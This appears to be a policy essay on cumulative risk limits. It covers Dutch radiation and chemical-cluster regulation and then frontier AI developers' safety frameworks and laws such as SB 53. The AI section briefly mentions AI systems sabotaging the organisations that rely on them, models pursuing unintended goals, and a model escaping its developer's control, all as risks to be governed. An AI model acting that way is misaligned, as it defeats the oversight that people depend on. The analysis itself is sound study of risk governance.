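Radiation was a good test of the policy because doses from different sources can be added in the same unit. Vaas, Blaauboer and Leenhouts (1990) added up these doses for the Dutch population in *Cumulatie in de blootstelling aan bronnen van ioniserende straling* and found three breaches of the limit for a single source. Two came from industrial discharges, by a thermal phosphorus plant and by the phosphate fertiliser industry, and the third came from a consumer product, the glowing mantles in gas lamps.

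The researchers also estimated the total for people with unusually high exposure. Some lived in places with more radiation, and others had habits, such as an unusual diet, that increased their dose. In each group the highest total was 5 to 6 in a million per year. For a person in both groups, the total could reach 8 in a million. For about 98 per cent of the population, it was between 0.3 and 1.5 in a million.

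Some sources therefore exceeded their own limit while even the most exposed people remained below the ceiling of 10. If the government had enforced only the ceiling, it would have had no reason to act against any of the three. The study also shows that a regulator could calculate a total for the people most at risk without assessing every household in detail.

The gap between those people's risk and the ceiling depended on the assumed danger of radiation. The Dutch government assumed a 2.5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, but by 1990 ICRP was using 5 per cent. If the study used the government's figure, switching to ICRP's would raise the highest total from 8 to 16 in a million, well above the ceiling. The Health Council recommended a figure of 4 to 7 per cent in 1991, but the government did not change its assumption or its dose limits.

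The Health Council also doubted that a separate limit on total radiation made sense. If harm rises in proportion to dose, each source does the same harm regardless of the others, so limiting each one might be enough. The Council argued that a government that still wanted to cap each person's total risk should logically count every environmental hazard, not only radiation.

That is a reason to add more risks, and it does little to justify setting no limit on the total. But adding all hazards would be difficult, partly because, as the Council itself pointed out, a risk of 1 in a million means different things in different policies. In the policy on industrial accidents, it is the chance of being killed within the year. In the radiation policy, it is the extra chance of dying of cancer after a lifetime of exposure, divided by a lifespan of 100 years. Accidents can kill people of any age immediately,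 while cancers from radiation mostly appear late in life. This difficulty does not arise for a group of neighbouring chemical plants, whose accident risks can all be measured in the same way.

In the mid-1990s the government planned to relax both radiation limits. The limit for all sources would rise from 0.4 to 1 millisievert per year, and the limit for one source from 0.04 to 0.1, still a tenth of the total. Under the government's assumption about cancer risk, the new limit for all sources would correspond to a risk of 25 in a million. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of Parliament, a member named Vos objected that other industries might take the change as an invitation to bargain over their own limits.

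### The guide value for large accidents

For societal risk, Dutch policy compared each establishment with the line

F = 0.001/N², for accidents that kill 10 or more people.

Staatscourant's *Besluit kwaliteitseisen externe veiligheid inrichtingen milieubeheer* (2002), the draft of the decree that later made the limits binding, gives values for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths that all lie on this line. The table shows these values per million years, and the totals if several establishments were exactly at the line.

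| Accidents that kill at least | One establishment | Ten establishments | Fifty establishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 100 people | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 people | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A single establishment at the limit would have an accident that killed 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in 10 million years, and 1,000 or more once in a billion years.

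If n establishments are each at the line, their combined frequency is n × 0.001/N². The guide value does not limit n, so the combined frequency has no upper bound.

However, the line is so strict that a cluster would need many establishments to reach the totals that Britain allows. At 50 deaths, it permits one accident in 2.5 million years for each establishment, so 500 Dutch establishments at the line would together have the same accident frequency as one British site at HSE's 2001 limit. But the Dutch line is only a guide value, which authorities can exceed if they justify their decision.

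The TU Delft formula for dividing a national ceiling gives exactly this line for 1,000 independent installations, with the other values taken from the textbook's example. In practice, however, the line did not work as one installation's share of a national total, because it stayed the same whether the country had 500 installations or 5,000.

### What the decree kept

According to Ale, the 1989 limits did not become mandatory at once because little was known about the risks of activities outside the chemical industry, so the government could not predict the effect of strict limits on planning and permits. It decided to wait for more information. The government drew up a long-delayed inventory of places where risks exceeded the standards only after a fireworks depot in Enschede exploded in 2000, killing 23 people.

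An assessment from the early 2000s, published by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, found that at least 37,000 residents faced a risk above 1 in a million per year. About 14,000 of them lived near LPG stations and 19,000 near airports. The government had run short of money to deal with the LPG stations many years earlier. Its policy was to reduce the risks to 1 in a million by 2010.

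The government published its draft decree in February 2002 and gave the public six weeks to comment. The final version, Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), is dated 27 May 2004. It took effect that October, according to the planning document *Externe veiligheid* on Ruimtelijkeplannen.nl. The decree made a risk of 1 in a million per year the limit value for vulnerable buildings around a hazardous establishment. Authorities must observe this limit when they approve a zoning plan. For less vulnerable buildings, the same figure is a guide value, which allows exceptions for good reasons.

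Vulnerable buildings, including houses and schools, may not stand inside the 1 in a million contour, according to *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013). Societal risk has no such limit, but authorities must take it into account and weigh it against the benefits of the activity.

The draft's definition of individual risk covered only accidents within a single establishment. All the installations that one company ran together on a site would normally count as one source, and a neighbouring firm's installations would count as another. A house just outside the contours of three establishments could therefore face a combined risk of almost 3 in a million even if every firm complied with the rules.

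The draft also counted only accidents within one establishment when it defined societal risk. It called this risk "cumulative" only in the sense that it added the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people. A local authority preparing a zoning plan had to consult whoever issued permits to any establishment that helped determine the societal risk in the area. This could draw attention to neighbouring plants, but the draft set no value for their combined societal risk.

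Guinée and colleagues still listed a limit on cumulative risk from all sources in 1993, but every limit value in the 2002 draft applied to a single establishment. The draft kept the figure of 1 in 100,000, previously the maximum risk allowed from all installations together, as a more lenient limit for certain single establishments.

As an exception, establishments that already had a permit and wanted to make changes had a limit of 10 in a million near less vulnerable buildings, instead of 1. If an establishment's existing risk was between 1 and 10, that risk was its limit, so a firm at 7 in a million could stay there but not rise to 8. The more lenient limit also applied near less vulnerable buildings with few occupants, at most 240 person-hours per hectare per day, which is equivalent to thirty people working eight hours on each hectare. For homes, an authority could allow a changed establishment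 up to 10 in a million if the authority ensured that the risk would fall to 1 within three years.

The draft's articles give no reason for dropping the ceiling, but the permit system may be part of the explanation. An authority decides on one application at a time and can attach conditions only to that applicant's permit. Under a ceiling, it would also have to decide which of several firms must reduce their risk. Fixing each source's limit at a tenth of the ceiling settled that question only where there were ten sources or fewer.

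The ceiling would also rarely have given homes extra protection if every firm obeyed its own limit. Each establishment was limited to 1 in a million, so it would take more than ten to bring the total at a house above 10 in a million. Officials could reasonably have considered the ceiling unnecessary in such cases.

It would have mattered much more under the exceptions. Two older establishments, each imposing a risk of 10 in a million on the same less vulnerable building, would together impose 20 in a million, twice what the 1985 policy had allowed from all installations. According to PBL, a new aviation law limited risk to 10 in a million. One airport could therefore impose as much risk as the 1985 policy had allowed from all industrial installations together.

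Later experience also exposed problems with the limit for one establishment. Uijt de Haag and colleagues warned that because risk may change only slightly over several hundred metres, a small change in an assumed failure rate could move a contour a long way. Authorities treated the contour as an exact boundary, so a shift of a few metres could decide whether a house was permitted. In a 2001 test, consultants using different software had obtained significantly different results, which led the government to make SAFETI-NL and a single method compulsory.

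The draft rules also did not apply when a building was on the same industrial estate as the establishment that endangered it. This exception affected industrial clusters directly, because the limits did not protect people at neighbouring firms on the estate, who could be among those closest to an accident.

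## Dutch rules for industrial clusters since 2004

Under the 2004 decree, Dutch authorities can plan for an industrial area as a whole by drawing a single line around it, called a safety contour, and keeping housing outside. Rotterdam's port now relies on such contours. They limit how far each firm's risk may reach, but the decree set no limit on the combined risk from neighbouring firms, so people just outside a contour can still face the risks of several firms at once.

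### Why the decree did not limit the total

In the explanatory note published with the decree in Staatsblad, the government accepted that a limit on combined risk was technically possible, but thought it would be too hard to carry out and enforce. Firms would have to exchange data, and both they and the authorities would have far more administrative work. The government also thought such a limit unnecessary. Policy had assumed that the combined risk from adjacent firms would stay within the limits for existing situations, and the government wrote that practice had confirmed this.

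It gave no figures to support that claim, and the limits for existing situations were about to become stricter. Authorities had three years to reduce the risk from each establishment at existing homes to 10 in a million per year, and until 2010 to reduce it to 1 in a million. A combined risk of 5 in a million would have met the first limit but not the second.

An authority could still consider cumulative risk when it weighed the interests in a particular case. The official calculation rules also covered domino effects, so a firm's calculated risk should include some accidents that start at neighbouring plants.

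### How a safety contour works

Under article 14 of the decree, the authority that issues environmental permits sets the contour, with the agreement of the planning authority. It starts from the points where the risk from each firm's permitted activities falls to 1 in a million. It may make room for expected developments and consider cumulative risk and ways to limit group risk. Operators must hand over the data they have but need not make new calculations.

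Because authorities do not have to consider cumulation, they can draw the line either as an envelope around the firms' separate contours or where the firms' combined risk falls to 1 in a million.

If four firms each impose a risk of exactly 1 in a million at the same point on the envelope, someone standing there faces a total risk of 4 in a million. If the risk falls tenfold every 400 metres, the line where the total is 1 in a million would be about 240 metres further out. With ten such firms, the total on the envelope would be 10 in a million, the old ceiling for all sources together, and the line would be 400 metres further out.

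When a firm wants to expand, the authority normally checks the firm's risk at the nearest homes and other vulnerable buildings. Once there is a contour, article 10 requires the authority to check the risk at the contour instead. The firm's own risk there must be no more than 1 in a million, apart from a transitional exception for some older plants. The check does not count the risk that neighbouring firms add at the same point.

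Buildings inside the line are allowed if they have a functional link with the firms or the area. The note's examples include a customs office, a shared fire station and a hotel mainly for people who work there. A day nursery does not qualify, even if it only takes the workers' children. The authority does not apply the usual limits to linked buildings, so people who work in them may face a much higher risk than the decree allows elsewhere. A later decree on the transport of dangerous substances, in Staatsblad (2013), also exempts land inside a contour from its rules on building near transport routes.

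A municipality can reserve space for firms to expand, but this does not entitle any particular operator to use it. The permit authority decides who may use the space, one application at a time. Firms inside an envelope do not compete for a fixed amount of risk, so if one firm's risk at the line rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in a million, its neighbour's may still rise to 1 in a million.

A line based on total risk would make firms compete for the risk it allowed. If three firms already imposed a combined risk of 0.9 in a million at the line, a fourth could add only 0.1 in a million. The envelope avoids this competition, as HSE's limit for each reactor did.

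Authorities can at least use a contour to help decide which firms should work together. Under a regulation in Staatscourant (2016), they may treat the establishments inside one contour as a domino group. According to the 2004 note, firms in such a group must co-ordinate their safety policies.

### The line around the Waalhaven

Rotterdam and the province of South Holland adopted safety contours for three western parts of the port on 4 February 2014 (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2014). The contour for the Waalhaven, an older harbour close to the city, became final on 15 May 2018, unchanged from the draft, according to *Kennisgeving veiligheidscontour Waalhaven* (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2018). The province says contours now cover the whole port and industrial complex, and it regards clustering hazardous activities inside them as a provincial interest.

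The draft decision of 2016, *Ontwerpbesluit tot vaststelling van de Veiligheidscontour Waalhaven*, describes the first-come, first-served system that the authorities wanted to change. A firm's risk contour could expand until it reached the first vulnerable building, and developers could build right up to the edge of a firm's existing contour. Each new factory or block of flats therefore restricted what the other side could do later. With a fixed line, both sides would know in advance where they had to stop.

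The authorities began with the firms' existing risk contours, all of which had to fit inside the line. For sites that might change use, they estimated the largest contours that the permitted types of business were likely to produce. They then left a margin for existing firms to work more intensively and for changes in the calculation rules, which had moved contours even when a firm had changed nothing.

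Where possible, the line follows roads and the edge of the port. The draft explains several of the choices:

| Place | Side of the line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Office building at Droogdokweg 71 | Outside | Larger than 1,500 square metres and open to tenants with no link to the port |
| Allotment gardens nearby | Inside | One firm's existing risk contour already crosses them |
| RDM campus and a planned floating hotel | Outside | Vulnerable buildings with no functional link to the port |
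| Piers in the eastern Waalhaven | Outside | The zoning plan provides for large offices there |

The allotment gardens were the hardest case. The 1 in a million contour of Uniport, a container terminal, already covered part of them, and it could spread north if Uniport rearranged its site. The gardeners had no functional link to the port, but the authorities could not find another site for the gardens in the neighbourhood. The gardens could stay because they already existed and counted as less vulnerable, since people visit for limited periods, do not sleep there and can usually get themselves to safety.

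When Uniport applies for a new permit, the risk will be tested at the contour, which lies beyond the gardens. The contour sets no maximum for the risk to the gardeners, but Rotterdam promised to look for a site layout that kept it as low as possible. The regional safety authority advised on alarms and shelter in case of a toxic cloud.

The draft describes the contour as a boundary on the risks of individual establishments, and its account of how the authorities drew the line doesn't mention adding those risks together. The Waalhaven contour is therefore an envelope around the individual risks, with a margin for growth. Today's total risk at the line may be well below the sum of the firms' maximum allowances because of that margin, but the margin is meant for firms to use.

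The contour does not limit group risk. An environmental study for the zoning plan found no direct relationship between group risk and the contour's position. According to the draft, port-related offices could also bring more people into the area and expose them to greater risks than they would face without a contour. The authorities proposed to limit this by keeping out people who had no need to be there.

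Article 13 of the 2004 decree requires the authority to state the group risk of each establishment and how much the new buildings would add, but it does not require a total, even in a zoning plan for a whole port. A reader of the plan could therefore find that every firm is below the guide value without learning how often a disaster might happen somewhere in the port. No Dutch authority appears to have set a total for a cluster's group risk and given each firm a share.

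The contours can be moved. In March 2023 the provincial executive considered a proposal to revise the line beside a busy beach at the western end of the port (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Definitief besluit herziening veiligheidscontour Maasvlakte 1 en 2 2023*, 2023). Nobody had objected to the draft, according to the text of the decision.

### The 2024 Act

While the government was preparing a new Environment and Planning Act, its infrastructure ministry commissioned a study of cumulation in ten policy areas, from pesticides to railways. In the resulting report, *Cumulatie in risico- en veiligheidsvraagstukken*, Kleinjans, Ale and à Campo (2016) found that people had debated the subject for thirty years without agreeing on a definition. They thought that policy on hazardous plants already took cumulation into account, although industrial accidents had kept the discussion going. Their options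 included doing nothing and giving cumulation a central role in the new Act.

The Act came into force on 1 January 2024. Its detailed rules on hazardous plants are mainly in the Environmental Quality Decree, which keeps the limit of 1 in a million for vulnerable buildings. Authorities now apply the limit to an "activity" instead of an establishment. They use fixed distances, focus areas and risk areas to control what may be built nearby.

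Annex VII of the decree lists fixed distances for common activities, so that nobody has to calculate the risk. This was already the usual approach under the 2004 decree. The note to that decree estimated that standard distances covered more than 90 per cent of the establishments concerned. Fixed distances save a lot of work but make cumulative risk harder to see. A draft decree of 2026, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, would set a distance of 50 metres for certain manure digesters and 20 metres for some stores of flammable substances. A house 60 metres from such a digester and 25 metres from such a store would comply with both rules, but there would be no risk figures to add together.

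Focus areas, defined in article 5.12, are places where a building does not sufficiently protect people from an accident without extra measures. There are separate areas for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. An authority must consider group risk before it allows new buildings or hazardous activities in these areas, though it has some discretion in what it decides. Under article 5.14, it can also designate areas where new buildings must meet stricter standards against fire or explosion.

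These maps are useful for deciding where a school needs better protection, but a focus area shows only where an accident could do harm, not how likely one is. If a second ammonia plant opened beside an identical one, the toxic cloud areas would almost coincide and the map would hardly change, although the chance of an accident would roughly double.

The risk area, in article 5.16, succeeded the safety contour. The 2026 draft would replace "activities" with "an activity" in the article's first paragraph. Under the current wording, one could argue that the limit at the boundary applies to all the activities in the area together. The new wording suggests that each activity would be tested separately, as in the Waalhaven. The draft would also exempt the individual risk of "an activity" in a risk area from part of the permit test in article 8.10a.

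The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat says some of the changes correct mistakes made when it moved the old rules into the new system. That is consistent with it never having intended to limit the combined risk. If the draft becomes law, it will be harder to base such a limit on article 5.16.

The calculation rules have changed too. The State Secretary for Infrastructure and Water Management's *Amendment of Safeti-NL and Calculation Requirement for Environmental Safety* (2024) was a draft regulation to make a new version of the official risk software compulsory from January 2025. Consultants tested the change on 59 companies, including 40 chosen because their results were likely to be sensitive to it. The area inside the contour grew at 19 companies and shrank or stayed the same at the rest. Only one vulnerable building fell inside a new contour.

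Those results justify the margin that the Waalhaven authorities had left for changes in the rules. But the consultants compared each company's new contour with its old one. Several small increases around the same neighbourhood could noticeably raise its total risk without bringing any building inside any one company's contour.

### Chemelot, where many companies share one permit

Chemelot, in the south of the Netherlands, is organised differently from the port of Rotterdam. DSM once ran all the chemical plants on the site, then gradually sold them. By 2018 more than 150 companies and institutions shared its 800 hectares, and eleven of them handled enough dangerous substances to fall under major-accident law. The plants were still closely connected and all operated under one environmental permit, held by a partnership called Chemelot Site Permit.

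After four serious incidents in 2016, one of them fatal, the Dutch Safety Board, the country's independent accident investigator, examined the site. *Chemistry in cooperation* (2018) found poor maintenance, inadequate work instructions and risks that companies had underestimated or missed. Some plants were designed in the 1960s and 1970s, and neither the companies nor the authorities showed much urgency about modernising them. The companies mainly tried to comply with the rules, and the Board thought this was not enough for such a large site next to residential areas.

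An accident on 31 May 2018 showed why the companies could not manage all their risks separately. While OCI Nitrogen was starting up its melamine plant, ammonia escaped through a chimney and came down on the neighbouring Fibrant plant, where hundreds of people were present for major maintenance. OCI Nitrogen had expected a release, but it was larger than normal, and its size became clear only when some of them fell ill. The number of people in danger depended on Fibrant's maintenance schedule, which a study of OCI Nitrogen's equipment alone would not have covered.

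The Board held that each company was primarily responsible for its own plants, but that the companies also had a joint duty to act on the risks they shared. It told them to identify and reduce those risks together, aim to do more than the law required and bring in independent critics. It also wanted the province of Limburg to be able to hold both the individual companies and the partnership to account. Limburg's position was awkward because it regulated the site while also owning part of the research campus inside it, where about 2,500 people worked or studied, and promoting the campus's growth.

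Unlike a safety contour, the shared permit could in principle limit the combined risk from all the companies at Chemelot. If they formed one establishment, the limit of 1 in a million would apply to their total risk. The partnership would then need to decide how much risk each company could contribute. The Board's summary describes its formal powers over compliance with the permit, but does not mention numerical shares of the risk.

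However, treating the site as one establishment may let its companies escape the duty to exchange information under the law on domino effects, which applies between establishments. The Dutch Safety Board found that the authorities did not explicitly check how companies under a shared permit controlled the risks they posed to each other. It asked the minister for powers to deal with domino effects between these companies much as between separate sites. The Board still wanted the law to allow shared permits, because Chemelot's, the only one of its kind for a Dutch chemical cluster of that size, had made co-operation compulsory and given the partnership real authority.

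### The study of the six clusters

*Safety in (Petro)Chemical Clusters and Stand-Alone Companies* (van Nunen, Swuste and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the problem was more general. The Netherlands has six large chemical clusters, including Chemelot, and government policy was to help them grow. The researchers interviewed 67 experts, reviewed documents and surveyed 11 inspectors who had worked both in clusters and at isolated plants.

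They found that authorities deliberately brought hazardous firms together to protect people elsewhere, but inspectors then went back to treating each firm in a cluster as if it stood alone. The policy could make the surrounding area safer without making the cluster itself safer, and clusters often include firms that major-accident law does not cover.

Van Nunen and colleagues also found that companies knew little about what could go wrong at neighbouring companies. Even firms with a legal duty to exchange accident scenarios mostly did so on paper and superficially. When companies drew up their own scenarios, they paid little or no attention to hazards from their neighbours. The official calculation rules may require domino effects to be included, but the result depends on the quality of the scenarios that firms supply. Authorities also cannot legally require firms just below the threshold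 of major-accident law to take measures against domino effects.

When firms co-operated, it was mostly on responding to accidents, for example by sharing a fire brigade or agreeing on shelters. They seldom analysed risks together, audited each other or planned maintenance jointly. The researchers recommended a central body for each cluster, with clear responsibilities, and wanted inspectors to treat each company as part of its cluster.

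Interviews can show how inspection works in practice much better than how dangerous a cluster is. The researchers did not measure whether clusters were safer than isolated plants, and said their method could not show this. Their findings support joint inspections and risk analysis, but they did not estimate any cluster's total risk or propose a limit on it.

### Can one operator answer for another's plant?

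A company at Chemelot or in Rotterdam could object that it does not control its neighbours. It cannot inspect their tanks, replace their valves or decide how many people they bring in for maintenance. Under a limit on total risk, it might have to cut its own risk because the firm next door had decided to expand.

In the 2004 note, the government also thought it undesirable for developers to put up new buildings that bring more people close to a plant and leave the operator to face stricter permit conditions. The same reasoning would apply if the newcomer were another chemical company. Van Nunen and colleagues also found practical obstacles to sharing responsibility. Firms may be competitors or have parent companies that insist on autonomy, and they find it hard to divide the cost of joint measures when some benefit more than others.

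The objection is convincing against holding one firm liable for another's mistakes, but a limit on total risk does not require that. The Dutch limits are addressed to public authorities, not to operators. An authority could calculate the combined risk from the data it already receives, then set conditions that each firm can meet at its own plant. Each operator would be responsible only for its own contribution, although the amount it was allowed to contribute would depend on its neighbours.

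That dependence is the main drawback of a shared limit, and it explains much of the appeal of separate ones. A firm deciding whether to build a plant that will last forty years wants to know that its permit will not shrink whenever another company arrives. An authority could offer some certainty by fixing each firm's share in advance and reserving part of the total for newcomers, but it would have to justify those shares to every firm that wanted more.

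## How frontier AI developers' risk limits are set, and who adds them up, 2023 to 2026

British and Dutch authorities set the limits for hazardous plants, but frontier AI developers mostly set their own. Each developer publishes a safety framework, which states the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each capability requires, and applies that framework to its own models. Recent laws require the largest developers to have such frameworks but let them choose the level of risk. In November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed common limits, which would hold every developer to the same rule but would not cap their combined risk.

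### What a safety framework limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the companies could define these thresholds by what a model can do. They could therefore keep the promise without estimating any risk.

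Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern help with chemical or biological weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the fourth covers systems that can automate research, especially on AI itself. Above the first threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "significantly" or set a maximum probability of catastrophe for Anthropic.

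The policy requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risk from every model it has released, and from internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. Like HSE's limit for a single activity, the policy applies to one company's operations. Anthropic adds up its own sources of risk, at least informally, but does not include those of other developers.

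Anthropic said when it introduced its risk reports that they would quantify risk across all its deployed models. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words, not numbers. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) as "low", and severe misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". These judgements may be sensible, but nobody can add up verbal ratings from different companies to get a total risk.

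OpenAI's 2025 framework defined the harm to be prevented as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used "critical capability levels", which describe what a model can do. Neither framework set a maximum yearly probability of harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that no developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate, and argued that each was setting a level implicitly through its choice of safeguards.

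Developers also judge whether they have reached their own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if, among other things, AI capabilities are improving at double the normal rate, probably because AI is doing much of the work. Progress multiplies, so if capabilities normally improve ninefold in a year, at double the rate they improve 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

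Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. If an outside evaluator with access to internal data can disagree with the company about one threshold, comparing several companies' positions from their public reports will be much harder.

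### Why Anthropic stopped promising an absolute level of safety

Anthropic's early policies contained a kind of limit. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The safeguards were supposed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

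In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment, citing cumulative risk. It argued that the overall risk of catastrophe depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, predicts that the change will upset people but notes that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

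Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also cautioned that its safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that the company's decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

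Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is probably when the combined risk would be highest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not committed to it. This is understandable because one company's pause does little about a reckless rival, but it also means that Anthropic has promised less restraint as the rest of the industry becomes more dangerous.

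### Judging a model by the risk it adds

A developer can also argue that its new model adds little to the risk from models that rivals have already released. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a biological weapon with the help of an AI model, and any one of five equally capable models would do. Withdrawing one model would leave the chance at 1 per cent, because the group could use another. Each of the five developers could truthfully say that its model added no risk, but the public would still face a 1 per cent risk that would disappear if all five withdrew their models.

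The order of release also matters, because the first of those developers added the whole 1 per cent and the other four added nothing, although all five models are now equally dangerous. HSE made a comparable argument when it accepted the new refineries at Canvey, but the additions there would have shown up in the total. When several models can substitute for each other, the sum of what each one adds can be far below their combined risk.

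The argument is much weaker for accidents that begin with a developer's own model. If a model might escape its developer's control, a rival's equally dangerous model does not make that escape any less likely or harmful.

Anthropic's policy restricts the company's use of marginal analysis. If the company concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal analysis to justify going ahead, its report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal analysis plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also promises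 to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

These are useful rules about disclosure, and the comparison is the closest any of these policies comes to addressing total risk. But they set no level of industry-wide risk at which Anthropic would have to stop. The policy defines the baseline as the risk that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. That risk is unavoidable only from the point of view of a single company. If every developer reasons this way, none of them treats any of the total as avoidable.

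OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That condition stops a company from matching the weakest safeguards in the industry, but several companies could still lower their standards one after another, each keeping its safeguards slightly stronger than those of the company before it.

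A company also affects the total risk through its influence on rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the company can reduce the overall risk from AI by showing that careful practices are possible and so pressing others to adopt them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), replies that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate. Assessing Anthropic's models cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what its competitors would have done without it.

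### Thresholds borrowed from other industries

Koessler and colleagues wanted developers to state limits on risk itself, as distinct from capability thresholds and from limits on training computation, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to put capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to determine decisions directly. They also warned that a firm with a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates. But they argued that a firm that has fixed an acceptable risk in advance will find it harder to justify accepting a higher one later.

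Koessler and colleagues gave the example of the British limit for nuclear power, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per plant per year. The words "per plant" are an important part of that limit, as HSE's change of mind in 1992 showed. An AI regulator that used the same number would have to decide whether the equivalent of a plant was a model, a release or a company. Koessler and colleagues also imagined a company accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If that means 0.01 percentage points and the increases are separate, fifty such releases across the industry would add about half a percentage point.

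The American aviation standard that Campos and colleagues cite has the same property. It allows a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, airlines that together flew 100 million hours a year could have one about every ten years, or every five if traffic doubled.

Campos and colleagues went further towards a total by defining risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They thought regulators should set it through a democratic process and that, until regulators do, each developer should set and publish its own after consulting the public. One of their example tolerances is a yearly chance of at most 10 per cent that a large language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, helps somebody damage critical infrastructure.

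If that figure is society's tolerance for all AI systems, applying it to each developer separately would let the total risk exceed it. If five developers each ran a 10 per cent risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. To keep the total at 10 per cent, each developer's risk could be only about 2.1 per cent.

Under their method, a developer chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a measurable sign of protection, such as how often its safeguards stop an attack. The level of danger and the risk tolerance together determine the minimum protection required. Suppose a model without safeguards would cause a disaster with a probability of 1 in 100 per year, and the tolerance is 1 in 1,000. The safeguards must then stop 90 per cent of the danger. If five developers have to share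 that tolerance equally, each gets 1 in 5,000 and must stop 98 per cent. Safeguards that stopped only 90 per cent would leave each developer with five times its permitted risk.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to developers setting risk tolerances at all. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and elected institutions should decide which to accept. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the figure HSE later adopted for a single plant. Koessler, Campos and their colleagues agree that regulators should set limits, so the dispute is mainly about what to do until they do. There is also a practical reason to involve a regulator in calculating the total risk, because no developer can see enough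 of its rivals' unpublished data to do it alone.

### What the laws require

Developers' frameworks became a basis for regulation in Europe and the United States, according to GovAI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes stricter duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to carry "systemic risk". In the Act, this means a risk from powerful models that could spread widely through the European market, rather than a total for the whole industry. Under the code of practice published in 2025 to help providers comply, each signatory sets its own criteria for whether its model's risks are acceptable.

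California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more specific about the size of a catastrophe. As enacted, it covers the risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's 2001 limit also started at 50 deaths, but it included a maximum frequency for such accidents. SB 53 sets no maximum frequency. It requires large developers to publish their own thresholds and comply with their own frameworks.

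SB 53 is stricter than the developers about one kind of marginal-risk argument. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore exclude a risk because a textbook contains similar information, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it.

The law also requires developers to send information to a single office, California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report serious incidents to it, and large developers must also give it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with combined, anonymous information on the reported incidents. This would help anyone estimating the total risk, but a count of past incidents is weak evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, and the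 office has no duty to combine the developers' risk assessments.

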